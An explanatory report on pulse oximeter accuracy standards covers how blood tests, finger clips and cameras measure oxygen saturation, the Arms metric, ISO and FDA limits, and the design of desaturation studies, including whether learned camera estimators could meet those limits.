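# Accuracy standards for pulse oximeters, and whether contactless learned estimators can meet them

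## How oxygen saturation is measured by blood test, by finger clip and by camera

A pulse oximeter is an optical instrument, usually a clip on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen a person's blood is carrying without drawing blood. Anaesthetists took it up in the 1980s, and it is now routine in operating theatres, intensive care units, ambulances and many homes. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of the international standard ISO 80601-2-61, sets requirements for the safety and performance of pulse oximeters, including a limit on how far their readings may differ from a blood test. That limit was 4 percent for a long time and is now lower. Manufacturers test their devices against the standard, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refer to it in their guidance on what a manufacturer must show before selling one.

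Researchers have also tried to measure oxygen saturation with an ordinary video camera and no contact with the body, and some now use machine learning to estimate it from the video. Whether such a system could meet the standard depends a good deal on how each method produces its reading.

### Saturation and the values clinicians act on

Haemoglobin, the protein that makes red blood cells red, carries oxygen from the lungs to the rest of the body. Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin that has oxygen bound to it. SaO2 is the true saturation of arterial blood, which a laboratory measures from a sample. SpO2 is an optical device's estimate of SaO2, made without a blood sample. The "p" stands for pulse.

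In a healthy adult at sea level, SaO2 lies between 94 and 98 percent, according to *Pulse Oximetry with Two Infrared Wavelengths without Calibration in Extracted Arterial Blood*. Most treatment decisions depend on values at the bottom of that range or just below it. Saturation barely changes with the pressure of oxygen in the blood while it is high, but the relation steepens at around 90 percent, where a small further drop in pressure can lower saturation substantially. The British Thoracic Society (BTS, 2019) recommends a target of 94 to 98 percent for most acutely ill patients and suggests 88 to 92 percent for those at risk of hypercapnic respiratory failure, a build-up of carbon dioxide that extra oxygen can make worse. Many of the people at risk have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

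Giving everyone plenty of oxygen to avoid the problem would not be safe. A 2018 meta-analysis by Chu and colleagues found that acutely ill adults with higher saturations were more likely to die, and BTS reviewed it before writing its 2019 statement. Other bodies recommend slightly different ranges. The Brazilian Society of Anesthesiology, in *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, advises 92 to 97 percent around surgery and warns most firmly against aiming below 90. Too much oxygen can damage the eyes and lungs of extremely premature babies, for whom *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* gives 90 to 94 percent as an example. BTS is preparing a new guideline on targets and expects to publish it in 2027, according to its *Emergency Oxygen* page.

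These ranges all start between 88 and 94, and most are only four or five points wide, so an error of three or four points matters. If a patient's SaO2 is 91 and the clip shows 95, a nurse working to the 94-to-98 target has no reason to start oxygen.

### The blood test

The reference value has to come from an artery, because blood in the veins has already given up part of its oxygen. In *Validity of pulse oximetry measures for heart rate and oxygen saturation*, a test of oximeters at simulated extreme altitude, researchers numbed the skin, placed a thin tube in each volunteer's radial artery at the wrist and drew 1.5 millilitres of blood at a time, 15 to 21 times per person. Most draws took three to five seconds and a few took up to 15. The reference value is therefore an average over those seconds, during which saturation can change in someone breathing thin air.

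The sample goes into a CO-oximeter, a laboratory analyser that shines light of many wavelengths through the blood and calculates the concentration of each form of haemoglobin from the absorption pattern. It needs many wavelengths because blood contains more than two forms. Some haemoglobin may be carrying carbon monoxide (carboxyhaemoglobin), and some may be chemically altered so that it binds oxygen poorly (methaemoglobin). Saturation can therefore be stated in two ways, and *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) stresses the distinction. Functional saturation is oxygenated haemoglobin as a share of the haemoglobin able to carry oxygen, while fractional saturation is its share of all haemoglobin. If, of every 100 haemoglobin molecules, 80 carry oxygen, 10 carry nothing and 10 carry carbon monoxide, functional saturation is 80/90, or about 89 percent, and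 fractional saturation is 80 percent. ISO uses the functional figure as SaO2.

Older blood gas machines are unsuitable as a reference because they have no CO-oximeter and only calculate saturation from oxygen pressure, using the standard curve with a correction for acidity. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* describes how the calculation produces misleadingly good figures in poisoned patients.

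### The finger clip

A blood sample shows oxygen saturation only at the moment it is drawn. Before the 1980s, clinicians relied on occasional samples or on the bluish skin of a patient already short of oxygen (Moon, Daino and colleagues, 2026, *Pulse Oximetry*). Optical estimates can run continuously, and they are possible because haemoglobin changes colour when it binds oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than oxygenated haemoglobin does, while oxygenated haemoglobin absorbs more in the near infrared, just beyond what the eye can see.

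A finger clip has two light-emitting diodes on one side, typically red at 660 nanometres and infrared at 940, and a sensor on the other that measures the light passing through the finger. Skin, bone, connective tissue and venous blood account for most of the light lost along the way, and early ear oximeters could not separate this loss from absorption by arterial blood. Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented a solution in 1974. With each heartbeat the small arteries swell and the extra blood absorbs more light, so slightly less reaches the sensor. The pulsating part of the signal therefore comes, to a good approximation, from arterial blood alone, while the steady part comes from all the tissue and blood in the light's path. Engineers label the two parts AC and DC, after alternating and direct current.

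Dividing the pulsating part by the steady part at each wavelength, and then dividing the red result by the infrared one, gives the ratio of ratios, R:

$$R = \frac{AC_{red}/DC_{red}}{AC_{infrared}/DC_{infrared}}$$

The inner divisions cancel the effect of anything that dims the pulsating and steady parts in equal proportion. If the red diode fades to half its brightness, AC and DC both halve and their quotient does not change. In theory skin colour cancels in the same way, as *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* points out, but whether it does in practice is disputed. The outer division compares red with infrared, which makes R depend on oxygen saturation. As saturation falls, arterial blood absorbs more red light and less infrared, so the red pulsation grows, the infrared pulsation shrinks, and R rises. *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial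 saturation and the ratio-of-ratios* (Blaney, Sassaroli and Fantini, 2024) gives typical R values of about 0.4 at full saturation and 1.4 at 70 percent.

The last step turns R into a percentage by means of a calibration curve. The version in most textbooks is a straight line, SpO2 = 110 − 25R. Suppose the sensor records the following, in arbitrary units of light, before and after a patient's breathing falters:

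| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red: pulsating / steady | 60 / 5,000 = 0.012 | 81 / 5,000 = 0.0162 |
| Infrared: pulsating / steady | 200 / 10,000 = 0.020 | 180 / 10,000 = 0.018 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| SpO2 = 110 − 25R | 95 percent | 87.5 percent |

The patient's reading has fallen from normal to a level at which oxygen is needed, and the whole difference comes from a pulsation that makes up 1 or 2 percent of the light. This leaves little room for error. One point of SpO2 corresponds to a change of 0.04 in R, and in the "before" column a change of four units of red light out of 5,000 is enough to produce it.

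### Where the curve comes from

The constants 110 and 25 come from fitting a curve to measurements on people, not from the physics of light absorption. Manufacturers have healthy volunteers breathe air low in oxygen, record R while taking arterial blood samples, and find the curve that best converts R to the saturation measured in the samples. Moon and colleagues write the general form as SpO2 = a0 + a1R + a2R² + …, with constants specific to each device.

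Scattering prevents the curve from being derived from theory alone. Under the Beer–Lambert law, a solution's absorbance is the product of the absorber's concentration, its absorbing strength and the length of the light's path. That length is known in a glass cell, but a finger scatters the light, so red and infrared light travel different distances and applying the law directly overestimates saturation significantly.

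How much theory can contribute is nonetheless an interesting question, and Blaney and colleagues worked it out. They started from a modified Beer–Lambert law that allows for scattering and assumed that only arterial blood pulsates. Their result, with signs rearranged, is

$$SaO_2 \approx \frac{\varepsilon_{Hb,red} - \varepsilon_{Hb,IR}\,\rho R}{(\varepsilon_{Hb,red} - \varepsilon_{HbO_2,red}) + (\varepsilon_{HbO_2,IR} - \varepsilon_{Hb,IR})\,\rho R}$$

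Each ε measures how strongly haemoglobin with oxygen (HbO2) or without it (Hb) absorbs red or infrared (IR) light, and laboratories have measured all four. The only unknown is ρ, the average distance infrared light travels through the pulsating arterial blood, divided by the same distance for red light. With ρ at 0.65, a straight-line approximation around R = 1 gives a saturation of 108 − 23R in percent, close to the textbook 110 − 25R.

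Theory explains the shape of the curve, but the formula still needs a value for ρ, and Blaney and colleagues know of no definitive way to measure it in a living finger. They expect the underlying path lengths to vary from person to person, and think pulse oximetry works because the ratio of those lengths varies less. Since ρ and R appear in their formula only as a product, a ρ of 0.70 instead of 0.65 has the same effect on the result as an 8 percent error in R. By a rough calculation, this makes the device read almost two points too high near R = 1, even when its electronics work correctly. The calibration curve is an average over the volunteers who took part, so it fits a new patient only as well as that patient resembles them.

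A calibration curve also fits only the hardware it was made for. *A comparative study of accuracy in major adaptive filters* compares the textbook line with a curve from the chip maker Maxim Integrated's sample code, SpO2 = −45.06R² + 30.354R + 94.845. For the R values in the table above, Maxim's curve gives 96.8 and 85.7 percent, while the line gives 95 and 87.5. Neither is wrong in itself, because small differences in wavelength and component placement change the relation between R and saturation. Manufacturers keep the curves in their commercial devices secret.

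This method has two weaknesses, and both matter for cameras. First, most manufacturers calibrate between 70 and 100 percent, because they cannot safely lower volunteers' saturation much further. Moon and colleagues describe accuracy as declining below 80 percent and unreliable below 70. Second, when the finger is cold, the clip slips or the hand moves, the device may fail to find a valid R and fall back to a value near 1, which is 85 percent on the textbook line. The display then shows about 85 whatever the patient's saturation is, so a reading of 85 can mean either that the patient is in danger or that the device has no usable signal.

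A clip with two wavelengths can distinguish only two kinds of haemoglobin. It counts carboxyhaemoglobin as oxygenated haemoglobin, so someone with carbon monoxide poisoning may show a normal SpO2. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page lists poor circulation, skin pigmentation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish as other factors that can affect a reading.

### The camera

Oximeters can also measure light that comes back out of the skin instead of light that passes through the body. Hospitals already use forehead probes that do this, with the diodes and the sensor side by side on the skin. A camera can do it with room light from perhaps a metre away. Blood absorbs some of the light that enters the skin, and the camera records light that comes back out. With every heartbeat the skin darkens very slightly, far too little for the eye to see. Recording the pulse this way is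 called remote photoplethysmography, where photoplethysmography means the optical recording of changes in blood volume.

*Contactless Vital Signs Monitoring From Videos Recorded With Digital Cameras* (Molinaro, Schena and colleagues, 2022) reviews the usual procedure. Software finds a patch of exposed skin, commonly the forehead or cheeks, and tracks the brightness of its pixels from frame to frame in the red, green and blue channels. It then separates the pulse from movement and changes in lighting. For heart rate alone, the green channel works best because haemoglobin absorbs green light strongly. A heart at 220 beats a minute beats fewer than four times a second, so eight frames a second are enough to measure its rate, and an ordinary webcam records 30.

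Saturation is harder for a camera to measure, since it needs two wavelengths at which the absorption of the two forms of haemoglobin differs in a suitable way. The cameras in this review register only visible light, roughly 380 to 750 nanometres, so they have no infrared channel. Researchers have therefore used the blue channel instead of infrared and calculated a ratio of ratios from red and blue. Molinaro and colleagues describe the two channels as corresponding to 660 and 940 nanometres, but this is true only of their roles in the formula. Blue light is at the other end of the spectrum from infrared, and haemoglobin absorbs it quite differently, so the finger clip's curve does not apply and a camera needs its own calibration. A clip also has its own two lamps and shuts out most other light, whereas a camera has to measure a much weaker pulse using whatever light is in the room, through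 colour filters that each let in a broad band of wavelengths.

### Learned estimators

In the methods described so far, a person chooses every step of the calculation, including which channels to use, how to form R, and whether the curve is a line or a parabola. A learned estimator replaces some or all of those choices with a model fitted by machine learning. Researchers film volunteers while a reference instrument logs their saturation, then feed the video, or colour signals from it, into a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training procedure changes the constants little by little until the outputs come close to the logged values. A fair test uses people whose recordings were not used in training. *Remote Blood Oxygen Estimation From Videos Using Neural Networks* and *Contactless Blood Oxygen Saturation Estimation from Facial Videos Using Deep Learning*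 describe two learned estimators.

The finger clip's curve, like a learned camera estimator, is a model fitted to data from volunteers, and its constants were not derived from first principles. The two models differ in size and in what they take as input. The textbook line for the clip has two constants and one input, so an engineer can plot it and see what it will do at any R. A network that takes in video can use anything there that varied with saturation during training, including things unrelated to the colour of blood. In *Reflective oxygen saturation monitoring at hypothenar and its validation*, an experiment with a sensor on the palm, the volunteer was breathing more deeply and had a faster heartbeat at 72 percent saturation than at 98 percent. A camera can detect both changes, so a network trained on such recordings could lower its error by tracking them without measuring oxygen.

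## What a 4 percent tolerance means

Testers can check any device's SpO2 readings in the same way, whatever method produces them. They measure the oxygen saturation of an arterial blood sample and subtract it from the device's reading at the moment the sample was drawn. Repeating this on a group of volunteers gives a few hundred errors, some positive and some negative. ISO's accuracy limit applies to the accuracy root mean square (Arms), a single number calculated from all of these errors.

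A conforming device can make errors larger than 4 percent, though the figure is easy to mistake for a maximum. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, told the FDA that average clinicians "already struggle to understand Arms" (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*).

### The formula

To calculate Arms, square each error, take the mean of the squares, and take the square root of that mean:

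$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(SpO_{2,i} - SaO_{2,i}\right)^2}$$

Here n is the number of paired readings. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, has the same definition, and it pools every pair from every participant. Five invented pairs show the arithmetic:

| SaO2 | SpO2 | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 97 | −1 | 1 |
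| 92 | 94 | +2 | 4 |
| 86 | 90 | +4 | 16 |
| 79 | 82 | +3 | 9 |
| 72 | 79 | +7 | 49 |

The squared errors add up to 79, their mean is 15.8, and the square root of that mean is 3.97. This device would meet a limit of 4, even though one of the five readings is off by 7 points and comes from the volunteer with the lowest oxygen level.

The 4 percent limit is in percentage points of saturation, not a percentage of the reading. At an SaO2 of 80 percent, a relative error of 4 percent would be 3.2 points, whereas an error of 4 points would give a reading such as 84 percent. This report follows common usage and writes "4 percent" for the limit.

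Arms combines two kinds of error. Bias is the mean of all the errors, +3 in the table. Each error then consists of the bias b plus a deviation d from it, and squaring and averaging gives

$$A_{rms}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum (b + d_i)^2 = b^2 + \frac{2b}{n}\sum d_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum d_i^2 = b^2 + s^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. That leaves the bias squared plus the variance of the errors, s², where s is their standard deviation, or spread. In the table, these two terms are 9 and 6.8, which add up to 15.8, and the spread is √6.8, or about 2.6.

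### How far off a single reading can be

If a device has no bias, its errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and its Arms is exactly 4, then the standard deviation of its errors is also 4. About 68 percent of its readings will fall within 4 points of the blood test and about 95 percent within 8, so nearly a third will miss by more than the standard's 4 points.

If a patient's SaO2 is 84, this device will show 92 or more on about one reading in 44. The chance that a patient showing 92 is actually at 84 also depends on how many patients are at 84. On a ward where nearly everyone is at 96, most readings of 92 come from patients whose true saturation is higher. In an intensive care unit, more of them will come from patients whose true saturation is lower. The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers submit an inverse prediction plot, which shows which SaO2 values could produce a given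 SpO2 reading, but it sets no pass mark for the plot.

The percentages above describe pooled readings from many people, but one person's errors tend to resemble each other. Someone whom the calibration curve fits badly may get the same error on reading after reading. Suppose the spread of 4 combines a fixed error that varies between people with a standard deviation of 3.5 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1.9. About one person in six would then have a fixed error of +3.5 or more. Taking another reading would not remove that error, and the Arms would still be 4.

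Pooling also combines readings from very different levels of saturation. An oximeter's accuracy claim covers its declared range, which is ISO's term for the part of the display range with a specified accuracy. In practice this is 70 to 100 percent, although the device may also display numbers below 70. If a third of the pairs fall in each ten-point band, a device can have a root mean square error of 2 points between 90 and 100, 3 points between 80 and 90 and 5.9 points between 70 and 80, and still have an overall error of 4. This pattern is fairly benign, since most patients are in the top band. But the overall error would also be 4 if the device had errors of 2 points in both lower bands and 6.3 in the top band, where clinicians make most of their decisions about oxygen.

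Oximeters usually lose accuracy as saturation falls, so the benign pattern is more likely. The error at normal saturations therefore tends to be smaller than the pooled figure, at least in healthy volunteers in a laboratory. Hospital patients can be harder to measure. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* compares three oximeters with blood tests in 100 patients, at saturations between 86 and 100 percent, where oximeters ought to do well. The three devices still had Arms values of 2.91, 3.36 and 3.61.

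### Devices with the same Arms and different risks

Because Arms combines bias and spread, very different devices can have the same Arms. Each device in the table below has an Arms of 4. The last two columns assume normally distributed errors and a nurse who gives oxygen whenever the display is below 94, the bottom of the usual target range.

| Device | Bias | Spread | Patient at SaO2 91: display is 94 or more, no oxygen given | Patient at SaO2 95: display is below 94, oxygen given needlessly |
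|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 4 | 23 percent | 40 percent |
| Reads high | +3 | 2.65 | 50 percent | 7 percent |
| Reads low | −3 | 2.65 | 1 percent | 78 percent |

The device that reads high misses half of the patients at 91 percent, more than twice as many as the unbiased one. Its readings also vary less, so a clinician watching the display would have less reason to distrust it. The device that reads low almost never misses these patients, but it leads to treatment for many who don't need it. All three devices meet the same Arms limit because Arms squares each error, which removes its sign.

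Bias and random noise also have different remedies. A manufacturer who knows that a device reads 3 points high for everyone can shift its calibration curve, which lowers the Arms from 4 to 2.65 without any change to the sensor. Reducing random noise from one moment to the next requires a better signal or averaging over a longer time. Averaging slows the device's response when a patient deteriorates, and it doesn't reduce bias.

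An Arms limit caps the bias, since a device's bias cannot be larger than its Arms. But a limit of 4 would still permit a device that consistently read almost 4 points high for every patient. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of oximeters from an English home-monitoring scheme, concluded that Arms is insensitive to differences between patients that could matter clinically. ISO and the FDA have responded with separate checks on differential bias, which is how the bias varies with skin pigmentation. These checks do not cover the bias that all patients share.

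### Mean absolute error and limits of agreement

Researchers often report other measures of error, and their values are not interchangeable with Arms.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign. In the five-pair example it is 3.4, against an Arms of 3.97. It can never exceed Arms, and the two are equal only if every error has the same size. For normal errors without bias it is about 0.8 times Arms, so an Arms of 4 corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 3.2, and an Arms of 3 to about 2.4. Comparing a mean absolute error of 3 directly with ISO's limit, which applies to Arms, therefore makes a device look more accurate than it is.

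The gap between mean absolute error and root mean square error widens when a device is usually right and occasionally very wrong. Santos, Vollam and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Wearable Pulse Oximeters in the Prompt Detection of Hypoxemia*, had 33 volunteers wear several oximeters at rest and during everyday movements, and compared the readings with arterial blood. At rest, a finger-worn model called the AP-20 had a mean absolute error of 0.6 and a root mean square error of 0.82. After the volunteers had stood up and sat down 20 times, they were 2.15 and 4.68. A few large errors probably explain most of the gap between those two figures, because squaring gives large errors far more weight. This weighting is reasonable for a device that triggers treatment, since one error of 12 points can do harm that six errors of 2 points would not.

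The statisticians Bland and Altman developed limits of agreement to compare two instruments. The limits are the bias plus and minus 1.96 times the spread, and about 95 percent of the errors should lie between them. For the unbiased device in the table above, they run from −7.8 to +7.8, and for the device that reads high, from −2.2 to +8.2. The two devices have the same Arms, but their limits differ because the midpoint shows the bias and the width shows the spread.

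When bias is near zero, the limits of agreement lie about twice the Arms above and below zero. *Accuracy of vital sign monitoring using a photoplethysmography upper arm wearable device* tested an upper-arm sensor on surgical patients and reported a bias of −0.03, an Arms of 2.08 and limits of −4.14 and +4.09. The reference was another pulse oximeter, so these are not errors against SaO2. The best of the three intensive care devices had a bias of 0.61 and limits of −4.98 and +6.21. Those limits imply a standard deviation of about 2.85, which combines with the bias to give the device's Arms of 2.9.

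Whether a device passes can depend on the measure used. *Validity of pulse oximetry measures for heart rate and oxygen saturation*, the simulated-altitude test, accepted a device if its limits of agreement, including their statistical uncertainty, stayed within 6 points either way, twice the manufacturers' claimed accuracy of 3. Between 70 and 85 percent saturation, all three standalone oximeters had a root mean square error below 3, but only the Nonin M7500 also met the 6-point criterion. The paper attributes the discrepancy partly to a small increase in bias in the other two. The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers show limits of agreement on their plots but, as with inverse prediction, sets no threshold for them.

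### The limits in each edition and guidance

The 4 percent limit is older than the current standard, ISO 80601-2-61. It was already in the 2005 edition of ISO 9919, which ISO 80601-2-61 replaced in 2011, as a root mean square difference over 70 to 100 percent oxygen saturation. The first edition of ISO 80601-2-61 kept the limit, as did the second in 2017. ISO's list of the main changes in the second edition includes better protection against water and new clauses for homes and ambulances, but no change to the accuracy limit.

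The introductions to the 2017 and 2026 editions describe the requirements as those "achievable within the limits of existing technology". This suggests that the committees based the 4 percent figure on what oximeters could do, rather than on how much error a patient can safely bear. Treatment ranges are only four or five points wide, so a limit based on patient safety would probably have been lower.

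The FDA's 2013 guidance was stricter. It recommended an Arms of 3 or less for sensors that shine light through a finger, and 3.5 or less for ear clips and for reflectance sensors such as forehead probes. A camera also measures light that the skin returns, so the 3.5 limit would presumably have applied to it. The FDA's January 2025 draft recommends an Arms below 3 for all sensor types. In 2022, an advisory panel had told the agency that oximeters for clinical use should be more accurate and proposed lowering the Arms threshold. MedTech Dive reported in July 2026 that the FDA had still not finalised the draft.

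| Document | Arms limit | What has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9919, 2005 | 4 or less | Measured value |
| ISO 80601-2-61, 2011 and 2017 | 4 or less | Measured value |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 3 or less; 3.5 or less for ear and reflectance sensors | Measured value |
| FDA draft, 2025 | Below 3 for all sensors | Upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval |
| ISO 80601-2-61, 2026 | Almost certainly 3 or less | Apparently the measured value |

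The last row needs explaining because the foreword to ISO's third edition lists a reduced maximum Arms among the main changes but doesn't give the number. Two sources suggest it is 3. ISO's final draft, sent to members for a vote in December 2025, includes a graph of the probability of observing an Arms "less than or equal to 3,0" for different true values and sample sizes, and a committee would have little reason to draw it for any figure other than its own limit. Philips (2026), announcing a new finger sensor in July, referred to "the 3% level recommended by ISO and recognized by the FDA". A press release is weak evidence alone, but this one agrees with the draft.

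In the May 2026 clearance of Philips's sensor, FDA (2026) lists the 2017 edition, which has a limit of 4, as the recognised ISO standard. But Philips had designed its study with expected changes at both ISO and the FDA in mind, and the summary reports an overall Arms of 3 or less. The company's own announcement gives 1.6. In the United States, then, a manufacturer that met only ISO's old limit would already have fallen short of the FDA's recommendation.

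Most devices in one comparison were well within the old limit of 4 percent. *Comparing pulse oximeter performance using a common functional tester* lists results in volunteers for 12 devices, with Arms ranging from 1.39 for a $5,999 Nonin instrument to 5.08 for a $60 Biolight. Nine scored 2.82 or lower, including a $30 Walgreens clip at 2.27, and only one, at 3.26, fell between 3 and 4. In that sample, a limit of 4 mainly excluded very poor devices.

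### Point estimates and confidence limits

The last column of the table of limits matters as much as the numbers. The Arms from a study is a point estimate, a single figure calculated from the people who took part, and another group of volunteers would give a somewhat different figure. Under the older rules, a device passes if its point estimate is at or below the limit, even if that result is due to a lucky selection of volunteers.

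The FDA draft is stricter because it requires the manufacturer to show that the device is better than the limit. The manufacturer calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies, and the upper end of that range has to be below 3 percent. A device whose true Arms is exactly at the limit would pass about half the time under a point-estimate rule, but about one time in 40 under the FDA's proposal.

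How much this changes depends mostly on the number of people in the study. Twenty readings from one volunteer contain much less information than one reading from each of 20 volunteers, because errors from the same person tend to be similar. The rough figures below assume that each volunteer gives 20 readings, that the device has no overall bias, and that half of the error variance comes from differences between people.

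| Volunteers | Chance that a device with a true Arms of 4.5 measures 4 or less | Highest measured Arms with an upper confidence limit below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 percent | 2.3 |
| 24 | 8 percent | 2.5 |
| 150 | Under 0.1 percent | 2.8 |

With 10 volunteers, the minimum in the 2017 edition, a device that is clearly outside the old limit passes about one time in five. A poor device is more likely to pass in a smaller study. A confidence limit reverses this, since a small study produces a wide interval and a manufacturer with a good device gains by recruiting more people. For example, Santos and colleagues measured a root mean square error of 4.68 for the AP-20 after the standing exercise, based on 30 readings. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.47 to 7.72, which is consistent with both a very accurate device and a useless one.

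*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports the same effect in real devices. The study tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults, then used a computer simulation to draw many different groups of participants from the data. Eighteen of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which people were in the group.

The stricter rule costs money, and manufacturers object to the size of the studies the FDA wants, at least 150 participants against 24 in the revised ISO standard. Al-Faruque reported MDMA's argument that the agency had derived 150 from data on a device of borderline performance and that the number may exceed what a calculation of Arms requires. The rough figures above partly support this. A sensor with a measured Arms of 1.6, like the one Philips describes, would meet the FDA's confidence limit with 10 volunteers, while one that measures 2.8 would need about 150. But the Arms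 limit alone does not determine the sample size, because the FDA draft uses whichever of its criteria needs the most people, and those include comparisons of bias between groups with different skin tones.

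## How the tolerance is tested on people

To calculate an Arms, a manufacturer needs a few hundred pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings, spread from normal saturation down to about 70 percent. Patients rarely provide the low readings, because doctors treat anyone whose saturation falls to 75 percent. Manufacturers instead recruit volunteers for a controlled desaturation study, which ISO defines as hypoxaemia (a low level of oxygen in the blood) induced in a group of healthy adults under well-controlled laboratory conditions.

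The 2017 edition of the standard included this method in an informative annex, as advice. The 2026 edition has it in a normative annex, which anyone claiming conformity has to follow, although the introduction still calls it a "guideline". So a manufacturer can presumably no longer claim conformity based on a good Arms from a test of its own design.

### A study from start to finish

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time SpO2 Estimation from Chest Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, tested an adhesive chest patch that measures the light coming back out of the skin. The signal was weak, with the pulsating part making up about 0.17 percent of the red light, compared with the 1 or 2 percent typical of a finger clip.

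Six men and six women, with a mean age of 29, took part in the accuracy test. All had less than 3 percent carboxyhaemoglobin and less than 2 percent methaemoglobin, so neither could distort the readings much. An anaesthesia team placed a tube in each volunteer's radial artery after checking that the other artery to the hand could supply enough blood alone.

The volunteer then wore a nose clip and breathed through a mouthpiece. The team mixed nitrogen into the air to lower its oxygen content, and added some carbon dioxide because people short of oxygen breathe harder and exhale too much carbon dioxide. A mass spectrometer analysed every breath. An ordinary oximeter on the ring finger helped the team see when saturation had settled, but they did not use its readings as the reference.

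The team lowered each volunteer's saturation in steps, to 94, 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 percent. At each plateau they waited at least 30 seconds, drew a blood sample, waited at least another 20 seconds and drew a second one. The volunteer then breathed pure oxygen to recover, and the team repeated the descent. With one sample at the start, that made 25 samples and about 50 millilitres of blood per person. A CO-oximeter measured SaO2 in each sample.

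The test uses plateaus because an oximeter's reading lags behind the saturation in the artery. Blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the sensor, and the device averages over several heartbeats. If saturation is falling by one point every three seconds and the reading is 12 seconds behind, it will be 4 points too high even if the device is perfectly calibrated. On a plateau, saturation is nearly steady, so the lag causes little error.

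Researchers can also correct for the lag afterwards, with some freedom in how they do it. Lee and colleagues paired each blood sample with the reading nearest in time, without shifting either. Kirszenblat and Edouard (2021), in *Validation of the Withings ScanWatch as a Wrist-Worn Reflective Pulse Oximeter*, shifted each watch's record by the amount that best matched the blood samples. The average shift was 4 or 5 seconds, but the standard deviation was about 10, so for some volunteers the watch must have appeared to run ahead of the blood. Blood flow can't easily explain that, and it probably reflects noise in the matching. Choosing the best-fitting shift can only make the device look more accurate, though the effect should be small on stable plateaus.

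Lee and colleagues collected 300 samples. They dropped the 12 taken at the start and, following ISO's rules for trimming pooled data, 10 more with an SaO2 above 97 percent. The remaining 278 pairs covered 73 to 97 percent and gave an Arms of 2.91 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 3.34). The patch therefore met the limit of 4 that applied when they designed the study. It would also meet a limit of 3 if that limit applied to the measured value, but not if it applied to the upper confidence limit.

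The single figure hides a good deal of variation:

| SaO2 | Pairs | Bias | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 percent | 95 | +0.71 | 2.13 |
| 80–90 percent | 92 | −0.44 | 3.04 |
| 70–80 percent | 91 | −2.44 | 3.42 |

The patch read too low at low saturations, and Arms for individual volunteers ranged from 1.37 to 4.28. The pairs have to be spread evenly over the range because their distribution affects the overall Arms. Based on the table, the same patch would have had an Arms of about 2.5 if 70 percent of the pairs had come from the top band and 15 percent from each of the others.

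Some of the equipment would interfere with a camera, which has to see bare skin in the light of the room. A nose clip and mouthpiece cover part of the face, and a breathing mask covers more. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* reports that the laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where the Withings test took place, also shields the oximeters under test.

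### A reference oximeter in place of the artery

Drawing arterial blood is unpleasant for the volunteer, and a team can take only a couple of dozen samples from each person. The 2017 edition of the standard also allowed a cheaper method, which compares the device with an oximeter whose accuracy against blood samples is already known.

In *Wearable in-ear pulse oximetry validly measures oxygen saturation between 70% and 100%*, Bubb, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested an in-ear sensor against a finger oximeter, the Masimo Rad-5, instead of blood samples. The Rad-5's manual gives an Arms against blood of 2 percent or less. Twelve volunteers breathed through a mask connected to an altitude generator, which adds nitrogen to room air. A plateau counted as stable if the Rad-5's readings stayed within 2 points for at least 30 seconds. The team collected 1,200 pairs of readings, with up to ten from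 each ear at each of five plateaus.

These pairs show how far the ear sensor was from the Rad-5, and the standard's limit concerns how far it is from blood. The missing part is the Rad-5's own error. Call the tested device's reading D, the reference oximeter's R and the blood value S. Then D − S = (D − R) + (R − S), and squaring and averaging gives

$$A_{device}^2 = A_{trial}^2 + A_{ref}^2 + 2\,\overline{(D-R)(R-S)}$$

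where A_trial is the Arms against the reference oximeter and A_ref is that oximeter's Arms against blood. If the disagreement between the two devices is independent of the reference's error, and neither has an overall bias, the last term is zero and

$$A_{device} = \sqrt{A_{trial}^2 + A_{ref}^2}$$

A disagreement of 3.4 points and a reference error of 2 points combine to 3.9, just within a limit of 4. To stay within a limit of 3 with the same reference, the disagreement could be at most 2.2. Bubb and colleagues measured 1.9 and reported a combined Arms of 2.9 (the rounded figures give 2.8). The sensor received its European CE certificate based on this study.

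The independence assumption can fail in either direction. If the two devices' errors are unrelated, their disagreement already includes the reference's error. Adding that error again counts it twice, so the true Arms is smaller than the formula gives. If both devices instead read 3 points high on the same volunteer, they agree perfectly and the comparison does not reveal the error. The formula then accounts for it only through the reference's published Arms, which comes from other volunteers.

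Two optical devices are quite likely to share errors, since both depend on light that has passed through the same person's skin and blood. Both count carboxyhaemoglobin as oxygenated haemoglobin, for example, so Bubb and colleagues had good reason to require volunteers not to smoke for 48 hours beforehand. A camera study that records only finger-clip readings for comparison would also miss such shared errors.

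The FDA recommends the arterial method. ISO may have moved the same way, since the title of the binding annex in its 2026 edition mentions only "invasive studies". A separate, non-binding annex covers the use of a "transfer standard", presumably a device already checked against blood, and the ISO foreword describes that use as being for product development. If ISO has made this change, comparison with another oximeter can still help a manufacturer develop a device but can no longer establish conformity.

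### Why a simulator cannot replace volunteers

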